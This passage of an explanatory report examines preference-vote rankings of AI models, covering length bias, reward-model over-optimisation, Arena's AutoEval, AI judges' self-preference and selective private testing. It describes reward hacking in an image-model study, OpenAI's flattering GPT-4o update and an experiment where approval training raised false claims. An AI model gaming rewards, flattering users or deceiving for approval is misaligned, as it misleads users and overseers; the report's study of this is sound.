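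For example, suppose that before training, half of a chatbot's answers are short and score 1, and half are long and score 2, for an average of 1.5. After training, a tenth are short and score 1.1, and the rest are long and score 2.1, for an average of 2.0. Answers of each length have improved by 0.1, so the other 0.4 of the 0.5 gain comes from writing more long answers.

In the real data too, a large part of the gain came from the shift towards longer answers. The researchers then trained chatbots with a reward for length alone instead of the reward model, and this reproduced most of the improvement. AI judges measured that improvement, though, and they may favour length more than people do. Penalising length and rebalancing the training data both limited the growth in length, but no remedy worked well in every setting.

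More recent work supports the suspicion about AI judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, found that people preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, adjusted for ties. Ten of the twelve judges preferred it more often. When people called a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judges chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average. A judge with no preference for length should have been near 50%. A developer who replaces votes with these judgements is therefore likely to get even longer answers.

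*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three preferred longer answers but one, Skywork, did not, possibly because of how its developers trained it. The paper warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide biases such as a preference for length, so a developer should test for that separately.

Developers could also apply the idea of style control to the reward model. They would include a term for the difference in length between two answers while training the model, then leave it out when scoring answers. This has the same weakness as style control in a ranking, because some longer answers win by including something useful.

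### Arena's image study

Over-optimisation also occurs with real votes and current models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, on predicted votes alone. They tried two reward models, one trained on Arena's votes and a public one called PickScore. With both, the predicted score kept rising, while image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

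All six researchers work at Arena, including its founders Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica. They trained their reward model on about 5 million votes on more than 100 image models, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. They also slightly varied the brightness and colour of the images so that the reward model wouldn't depend on such details.

To stop the decline, they combined the predicted votes with explicit criteria. Google's Gemini turned each of 10,000 prompts into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, about the objects, colours and styles requested. A separate model answered the questions for every image. If an object was missing, the answer to any question about its colour automatically counted as "no".

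Training with a checklist alone encourages a model to add things that are not in the prompt. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and a model trained this way added a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers wrote more questions to penalise such additions, but applied them only to the roughly 31% of prompts that left little room for invention. Other prompts, such as one for a country road in an Impressionist style, allow extra details like a few flowers.

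They then looked through 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring tricks. It put garbled lettering into images that weren't supposed to contain text, and it made images look more like photographs when the user had asked for a drawing. The researchers built a detector for each and used them as vetoes. If an image scores 1.2 above average on predicted votes but contains garbled lettering, the predicted-vote part of its reward drops to zero. An image that avoids the fault gets no bonus. When they tried giving a bonus instead, the trained model beat the original 53% of the time, compared with 63% with the veto.

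Two AI judges compared images from each trained version of FLUX.2-dev with images from the original. The table shows how often the trained version won.

| Rewards used in training | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Predicted votes and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, plus the penalty for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
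| All of these, plus the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The last row shows the result of combining the two models by averaging the changes training made to them. This probably helped because the models often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups.

The Gemini column is probably too favourable. For each row, the researchers saved five versions during training and reported the one that did best on the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, so a Gemini judge may apply similar criteria. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the improvement was still present but smaller. On a second image generator, Ideogram 4, the improvement was larger with GPT-5.4 as the judge (62%, against 55% with Gemini), so shared preferences among Gemini models can't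 fully explain the gains.

Training on predicted votes made Ideogram 4 much worse when the researchers left out the checklist and the penalty for additions. The trained version beat the original in only 27% of Gemini's comparisons and 29% of GPT-5.4's, even though the training also rewarded accurate lettering.

People then voted on the best versions in Arena's image ranking. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 points to 1202, so the trained version should win about 60% of its battles against the original. The gain of 69 points is well above the margin of error for the difference, which is about 19 points. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to a 53% win rate and only just exceeds the margin. Arena's summary of the study lists the trained FLUX.2-dev as second in the live ranking, but the paper's table has four public models with higher scores, including the original Ideogram 4. The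 trained FLUX.2-dev may have been second among openly available models.

Live voters did not judge the versions trained only on predicted votes. AI judges rated those versions' images poorly, but they used written criteria that include faithfulness to the prompt, and voters may care more about beauty. So we can't tell how much the poor ratings reflect a gap between the predicted score and what people would choose, and how much they reflect the AI judges' different criteria. A few thousand live votes on one such model would settle this.

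The study also tested how many votes a reward model needs. When the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, Gemini preferred the resulting image model to the original 53.7% of the time. That rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Each figure comes from a single training run and 1,000 prompts, so the margin of error is about three points and the gains beyond 100,000 votes are uncertain. These results suggest that a developer with 100,000 good votes gets most of the benefit, which matters because developers don't have equal access to Arena's data.

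Ban and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two image generators and that nobody reviewed the checklist questions by hand. The tricks they found by inspection are also specific to images. A chatbot developer would have to inspect the chatbot's failures in the same way, and false but plausible claims are much harder to spot than garbled lettering.

### Scoring a model before people have voted

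On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to score a new model on the day of its release. The process takes less than an hour, while collecting enough votes takes days.

Arena takes a real battle, keeps the prompt and one of the two answers, and has the new model write a replacement for the other. The reward model then scores both answers. If the old answer gets 1.6 and the new one 2.1, the new model receives 0.62 of a win, by the same formula as before. Arena adds these predicted votes to the real votes on all the other models and calculates the scores as usual. It labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

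To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes cast through April 2026, then used it to score models released afterwards. The predicted ranking had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from real votes, and most of the predicted scores fell well within the real scores' margins of error. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

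Testing on later models was the right choice, because a reward model can easily do well on answers like those it was trained on. But a high correlation doesn't require very precise predictions. If 40 models were spread evenly over 200 points and the predictions had typical errors of ten points, the correlation would still be about 0.98. In the late November text table, the top four models were within 15 points of each other. AutoEval can show whether a new model belongs among the leaders, but it isn't precise enough to identify the best one. Arena recommends using it to choose a shortlist before a full round of voting.

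Arena also names several problems it hasn't fully solved. People's expectations change, so the reward model needs recent votes as well as old ones. A tie may mean two good answers or two bad ones. In a long conversation, the final vote may depend on something a model did much earlier. For programming, the reward model has to consider both whether the code works and how the result looks.

### AI judges and their own answers

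Arena trained a reward model instead of asking an existing chatbot to choose between the answers. It reports that the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than chatbot judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had trouble choosing between two strong answers. Chatbots used as judges also tend to favour their own answers.

Arena reports that models acting as judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so if people picked a model's answer in 40% of its battles, the model itself would pick it in 68%. On Arena's scale, that would move the model from about 70 points behind its opponents to about 130 points ahead.

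Comparing a judge's votes with people's votes is a better test of self-preference than counting how often the judge votes for itself, because a strong model deserves to win often. But AI judges may all favor some things more than people do, such as long answers. Any AI judge might then overrate a model that writes long answers, and this would look like self-preference when the model judged itself.

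*PRIMEAPE* allows for this with two subtractions. Suppose a judge prefers answers from its own model family 60% of the time and people prefer them 45% of the time, an excess of 15 points. If six unrelated judges show an average excess of 10 points for the same answers, subtracting that leaves 5 points as favouritism towards the judge's own family.

Studies that use different comparisons reach different conclusions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (interval 1.18 to 1.26). Every judge favoured its own answers, even the judges whose answers were among the weakest. A taste shared by all the models can't explain this result, because the other judges were AI models too.

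*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found much less self-preference. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points higher than that of other models, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. Two of the ten judges were hardly usable because they gave at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores. Telling a judge whose work it was reading biased the scores in both directions. Operators should therefore hide the models' names from AI judges, as Arena hides them from voters.

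The medical study is the better guide for ranking models because it asked judges to put competing answers in order, but the size of the effect it found can't be assumed to hold for everyday chat. When an AI panel ranks a model, it is safest to exclude that model's own votes, and preferably those of related models.

Excluding related models is difficult. *Preference Leakage* (Li, 2026) found that AI judges also favour models trained on data written by the judge or by a related model. Many developers train on text from other companies' chatbots, and outsiders often can't find out which ones.

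### Using the same votes to rank, predict and train

Arena now uses its votes to rank models, train the reward model behind AutoEval, and help its router choose a model for each prompt. The votes were also used to train two image generators, which Arena then entered in its own ranking. A fault in the votes can therefore affect all of these without showing up in any of them.

If voters usually can't tell whether the parent who asks about medicine was given the right dose, a reward model trained on their votes is unlikely to learn to score the right dose higher. A chatbot trained on that score then gets little or no reward for accuracy, and AutoEval predicts that voters will like its answers. New voters do like them, because they can't check the dose either. The reward score, AutoEval's prediction and the new votes can therefore agree even when the dose is wrong, since all three depend on the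 judgment of people who couldn't see the error.

New votes can test whether people prefer the output of a model trained on predicted votes. The image generators got their final scores from new votes, which people cast after the training and without knowing the models' names. If the training had only exploited the reward model's errors, those voters could have rejected the images. The gain of 69 points is therefore good evidence that Arena's visitors prefer the trained model's images. It isn't independent evidence that other people would, because the prompts and votes used in training came from visitors to the same site.

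AutoEval has no such protection before the votes arrive. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to please a reward model built on Arena votes, and AutoEval then scores it with a similar reward model. The chatbot will have learned to exploit mistakes that both models probably share, so its score is likely to be too high. A correlation of 0.98 across ordinary new releases doesn't rule this out, since one or two inflated scores among 40 would barely change it. Arena later replaces the predicted score with one based on real votes, but developers seek publicity on the day of release, when only the predicted score is available.

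An operator could reduce the risk by training the automatic scorer on votes from people whose votes it never sells or uses to train chatbots. It should also publish each model's predicted score next to its final one. If voters rate a model well below its predicted score, the model may just have an unfamiliar style. If this happens repeatedly with one developer's models, the developer has probably been training against something very similar to the scorer.

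## How competition for votes changes what models produce

Developers have a commercial reason to give voters what they like, whether or not it makes a model more useful. A high rank brings publicity, which may attract customers and investment. Developers can also see which answers win, and making answers more appealing is probably cheaper than making a model more capable. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

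### From a high rank to a tuned model

Companies use their ranks for publicity. Meta cited an Arena score when it announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as first in every Arena ranking, according to ZDNet Korea.

We know much less about whether the publicity brings in money. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as an economically relevant signal, but they cite only one news article or company post for each group. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* (2026) repeats an earlier paper's claim that rank correlates with commercial adoption. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that rank causes adoption, because a better model would win more votes and attract more customers anyway.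 Still, developers have a reason to compete for rank if they believe it brings in money, and they presumably believe this, because they advertise their ranks and buy evaluations from Arena.

Developers can learn what kinds of answers win by studying the votes that Arena publishes, its estimates of how much length and formatting matter, and the evaluations it sells. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers have also tested several private variants of a model and released the best.

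Tuning a model for votes is probably cheaper than improving the model, but this is an inference, because nobody publishes what the tuning costs. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on Arena-style tests, while gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, shrank or reversed. Early imitations of ChatGPT similarly picked up its style but not its knowledge.

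A small gain in appeal can also move a model a long way up the table. In early 2026, according to Hays and colleagues, the top model on Arena won 58% of its battles against the model in 20th place, a lead of about 56 points. LMSYS estimated in 2024 that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained the equivalent of 43 points. If that still held, that extra length would close about three-quarters of the gap between 20th place and first in a ranking without style control. Style control doesn't remove the reward for sounding confident or charming.

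### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on Arena. Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models* reported that this put it second, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version it released for download.

After users began asking questions, Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Llama 4, including the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). One commenter on TheZvi, a newsletter about AI, wrote instructions for winning on Arena that began with praising the user.

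Arena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, behind many models that had been available for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it changed the policy. Meta told The Verge that it tried all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena hadn't expressly forbidden customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta hadn't told readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

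Two versions of one Meta model ranked 30 places apart, which is the clearest public sign of how much tuning for voters can achieve. We can't tell how much of the gap came from style, because Meta hasn't explained how the versions differed, and the experimental one may also have been better at conversation in other ways. Tone probably contributed, since the experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena tested a correction that included tone.

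Meta's decision to release a different version suggests that the experimental one was not better for most purposes, since Meta would otherwise have had good reason to release it. The company may have judged that outside developers, who adapt the model for their own products, wanted plainer answers than Arena's voters did.

### How user approval helped to produce a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a related problem in the same month, though it came from feedback on its own product rather than from a public ranking. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

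OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. In post-training, OpenAI grades answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

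In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.48. At 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.64 to 0.52, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed. Several changes could each shift the balance a little and look harmless when tested alone.

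OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new version generally did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and how much they used it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

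After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would:

- test for sycophancy before each release
- treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good
- give more weight to its testers' impressions
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. The two posts can't show how well OpenAI has kept these commitments.

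OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report training the same model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. So we can't say how much of the flattery that data caused. OpenAI said users' stored memories may also have contributed in some cases.

A thumbs-up differs from a vote on Arena because the user rates a single answer and knows which product wrote it. But OpenAI's user tests also included side-by-side choices, much like Arena battles, and these didn't reveal the problem either. OpenAI noticed it within two days of completing the release, partly through feedback from people who were using the new version for their own purposes. A company that serves a model to millions of people can find out that they've tired of it, but a voter on Arena usually uses a model for only a few minutes before moving on to another pair.

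### Models trained to win over simulated audiences

Both companies in these cases changed several things at once. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is a controlled experiment on whether training a model to win an audience's approval makes it less honest. It used two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions for each source text. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom gave their thoughts on the two versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts.

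They tested each trained model against its original on 1,024 new source texts per job and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of comparisons with the original.

| Model and job | Gain in win rate | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
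| Qwen, sales | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and the models had the source text. Even so, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article reported at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common. Across both models and all five kinds of fault, nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was the rate of false claims in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

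El and Zou's summary makes the effect sound larger than these figures do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training method and the deception figure from text feedback. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

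Most of the individual increases are small enough that they could be due to chance, if we treat the messages before and after training as separate samples. The clear exception is Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing false claims rose from about 17 to 49. El and Zou ran their checks three times and got similar results, but this shows only that GPT-4o judged the same messages consistently. Nine of the ten rates rose, which is less likely to happen by chance, although the rates aren't independent because some come from the same messages.

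The false claims can't explain most of the trained models' success either. Fewer than 3% of Llama's sales pitches contained one, so nearly all of its extra wins came from pitches that GPT-4o rated as accurate. Qwen made more false claims about products but gained almost no support. This training may therefore lead models to make more false claims even when those claims don't gain support. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show whether the audience's preferences or just the extra training caused the increase.

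GPT-4o-mini playing a shopper may choose differently from a real shopper. The simulated audience saw the messages but not the source texts, so it could not detect invented details. Real buyers can also read reviews, return the product and avoid the seller next time, and real voters hear from the other candidate.

El and Zou checked one result with people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The simulated audience therefore approximated people's first reactions to sales pitches well. El and Zou didn't repeat the check for campaign statements or social media posts.

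The experiment suggests only that training a small model to win approval can make it somewhat less truthful, even when the audience isn't asking for falsehoods. The size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task. El and Zou's training also had no separate reward for accuracy, whereas a large developer would include one, as OpenAI does.

### A contest that never settles

Developers also respond to one another. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, used game theory to work out what happens when every developer can pay to raise its score on a benchmark. In their model, each developer has an AI system of fixed quality and chooses how much effort to spend on tuning it for the test. Its payoff is

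reward for its rank − cost of its tuning

and its score depends on the quality of the system and the total amount of tuning. The developers know how good one another's systems are, but the benchmark's operator doesn't.

Suppose developer A's system would score 80 without tuning and developer B's would score 79. First place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and tuning costs 1 for each point gained. If neither developer tunes, B can spend a little over 1 and take first place. A then has a reason to spend a little to take it back, and so on. When the race becomes too expensive, one of them gives up and spends nothing. The other can then cut its spending, which gives the first a reason to start again.

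A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This example has none, and Chen and colleagues proved that current benchmarks generally have none either. They also proved that at any equilibrium, the systems are ranked in order of quality. But developers may never reach one, so a reader who sees B ahead of A can't tell whether B is better or its developer has just spent more recently.

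Their remedy is tune-before-test, in which the operator gives every system the same tuning on the test's kind of task before measuring it. This works because tuning has diminishing returns. In the example, suppose that after this shared tuning, each further point costs 12. Taking first place would then cost B more than it is worth, so B doesn't try. A has no need to tune either, and the better system ranks first. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, enough shared tuning produces exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody spends anything extra.

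They tested the idea on five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. After 3,000 steps of shared tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. That figure is probably an extrapolation. The ranking was also easy to keep stable, because each model was at least twice the size of the next one down, and so they differed much more in ability than the leaders on Arena do. When two systems are almost level, tuning could decide which comes first even if each step has little effect.

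The remedy would also be hard to apply to votes. Arena can't retrain models that run on other companies' servers. If the companies tuned every model on Arena's votes themselves, voters would be comparing versions that nobody else uses. Style control has a similar purpose and is much easier to apply. It removes most of the reward for extra length and bold type, though it doesn't make them harder to add.

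The model also assumes that tuning for the test adds nothing of value. That's reasonable for a multiple-choice exam, where a developer might train its system on the format of the questions, but not for the letter about the boiler. A developer that studies thousands of votes on such letters and trains its system to be polite and specific improves the letters as well as its score.

### Has the competition made models more useful?

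Defenders of preference rankings can argue that competing for votes is a good way to learn what people want. Voters dislike needless refusals and answers that ignore the question, so a developer that fixes these faults helps its users and wins votes. OpenAI made a similar point about product feedback even after the GPT-4o episode, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence. It tracks 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena's leaderboards from March 2024 to September 2026, and compares eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, to find where each developer's new releases improved most.

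Developers improved more in the categories where they had been further behind. For every ten points further a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained 4.8 more points. The pattern held for ten of the twelve developers with enough releases to test. Some of this would happen by chance, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues checked for this and concluded that noise couldn't explain all of it.

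The scoring formula alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because it rewards improvement most where the contest is close. A ten-point rating improvement adds about 1.4 percentage points to a developer's win rate against an equal rival, but only half a percentage point against one 400 rating points ahead. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers catch up because progress is easier in areas they have neglected. If so, users gain from the competition, since models lose their worst weaknesses.

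The field also became more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the leader and the tenth model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. This narrowing does not prove that the models have become equally capable, because scores can also bunch together when voters no longer notice the differences between good models or when more voters reject both answers.

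Raman and colleagues found no sign that competition had made all the models good at the same things. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had a different pattern. Their theory shows why such differences can last. In one example, two developers compete on two skills, and each is four times as productive at a different one. Each does best by putting all its effort into its own speciality, even though both face the same test. But models with different strengths may still write in much the same way, as the near-identical metaphors about time suggest.

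To see whether people use the models that voters like, Raman and colleagues also examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the text the researchers could match. This is consistent with votes reflecting real usefulness, but the band is wide, since the leader would beat a model at the bottom of it about 70% of the time. Newer models tend to be better and more popular, and some people may choose a model because of its rank. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the ranking caused any of these changes.

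Arena's fact-checks show that a model can become more popular without becoming more accurate. By July 2026, accuracy had risen along with popularity only for OpenAI's main models, which suggests that competing for votes doesn't reliably improve models in every way. The fact-checks don't show that tuning for votes made any model less accurate, since developers change many things between releases.

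OpenAI's GPT-5.3 led the French government's ranking only after the correction for length and formatting, which suggests that a developer doesn't have to tune its models to please voters. OpenAI may have become wary of user approval after April 2025, but the result would fit equally well if it had put its effort into programming.

The operator can partly control what developers compete on. In the model by Raman and colleagues, weighting a category more heavily in the overall score gives developers more reason to improve in it. Arena already has a measure of accuracy that it could use this way. As long as Arena leaves its factuality correction off by default, a developer that makes its model more accurate gains in the headline ranking only if voters notice the improvement.

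## Protecting a ranking from selective entry and manipulated votes

A developer can climb a preference ranking without improving its models by entering many versions and publishing only the one that scored best. The votes may all be sincere, so filtering out careless or dishonest voters doesn't prevent this. Voters who want a particular model to rise can also vote against their real opinion or choose prompts that favor that model.

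### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants of a model, each with a true score of 1500. Arena tests each one under a code name until its score has a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 votes per variant against evenly matched opponents. (The standard error is the typical size of the random error, about half the published margin.) If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be two standard errors too high, at 1520. If the developer publishes only that score, its model will be overrated by 20 points.

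The error grows slowly with the number of variants. At the same standard error, it averages about 6 points for the better of two, 15 for the best of ten and 22 for the best of 50. Quadrupling the votes on each variant halves the error. For comparison, only 15 points separated the top four models in the November 2026 text table.

Scoring the winning variant only on votes cast after its release removes the error, because the luck that helped it in its private test doesn't carry over to new voters. On average, the variant scores 1500 in a fresh round. If Arena instead adds 1,200 fresh votes to the 1,200 that won the variant its place, the average error falls only to 10 points, and with 4,800 fresh votes it is still 4 points. Hays and colleagues likewise say that developers can't benefit from lucky private tests as long as the public ranking excludes the votes from those tests.

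Arena labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. The label warns readers but doesn't change the score. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether it then drops the old ones from the calculation. It is able to drop them, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its tables using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason.

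Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the standard error. The best-scoring variant will then appear about 28 points better than the average one, with about 14 of those points due to luck. Scoring it again using only fresh votes would remove the part due to luck.

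*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that supports Arena's side, argues that this testing is a service because helping developers choose their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That's reasonable if voters prefer the most useful variant. But a developer that tests 27 variants gets far more help than one that tests a single model, and it learns only which variant appeals to Arena's visitors.

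### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* accused Arena in April 2025 of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. Singh and colleagues combined data from several sources, covering two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own language models on Arena. The team began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. Other members work at universities and at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that also develops models.

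To find private variants, the researchers behind The Leaderboard Illusion collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. We don't know how many of Meta's 27 variants were candidates for the same public entry or how many votes each received, so we can't tell from the count how much selection raised Meta's score.

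Arena replied that it had no secret policy. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. However, at least four of Cohere's nine were part of the study's own experiments.

The rules that LMSYS (2024) published described private testing of "an unreleased model". LMSYS would hide the model's name, collect votes until the rating settled or the developer withdrew the model, and report the result only to the developer. The sentence allowing several variants appeared only later, in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025. A small laboratory that read the original rules would hardly have guessed that it could enter 27 variants and publish only one.

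The two sides also disagree about how much selection raises a score. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, which can't both be right. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that it mixed real differences between variants with luck. The objection is fair, because a wide enough curve can produce a gain of any size.

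In Arena's own simulation, the error from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method used for the 27 variants gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible. A boost of 11 points can move a model several places near the top of the table, although Arena called such boosts "minimal". If 50 variants were each tested to Arena's current minimum of 1,000 votes, the average error would be about 25 points.

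Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores didn't really differ. But a developer that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from chance. With margins of about 21 points, publishing the better of two identical copies gains about six points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, probably because of both luck and real differences.

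### Who appears in the battles and who gets the data

Developers whose models appear in more battles receive more prompts, which they can use for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% and that the paper's figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. But the paper counts those separately as open-weight models, and its two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call them. In its reply, Arena didn't dispute the shares of OpenAI and Google.

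How much Arena data a developer gets also depends on who hosts its model. A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives. If another company hosted the model, the developer could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from its battles. Small developers of open models are more likely to rely on another company for hosting.

The study's most striking figure on unequal treatment is one of its weaker ones because it relies on small daily samples. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a start-up, exceeded 3.3%. The researchers calculated these rates from their 5,800 battles, perhaps 65 a day. A model whose true rate was 15% could easily reach 25% by chance on its highest day. Chance can't explain a tenfold gap, though, and Arena acknowledges showing the best models more often. The largest developers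 often have several such models, so the policy favoured them even if Arena chose models purely on quality.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They described all 205 as silently removed, but at least nine of these must have been among the 47, because the two figures add up to 252. This happened to 89% of open-source and 88% of open-weight models, only slightly more than the 80% of proprietary models.

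Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain. In one simulation, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the mix shifted from the first kind to the second halfway through. Removing one model at the halfway point changed the final order of all four. The removed model's results still counted, but they came almost entirely from the first kind of task. The researchers chose win rates that differed sharply between the tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem is possible, but not how serious it is on Arena. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it has kept a public list of them since June 2025.

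### Does training on Arena's data help?

More data is an unfair advantage only if it helps a developer rank higher. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team selected from users' requests. GPT-4o judged the copies' answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

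| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
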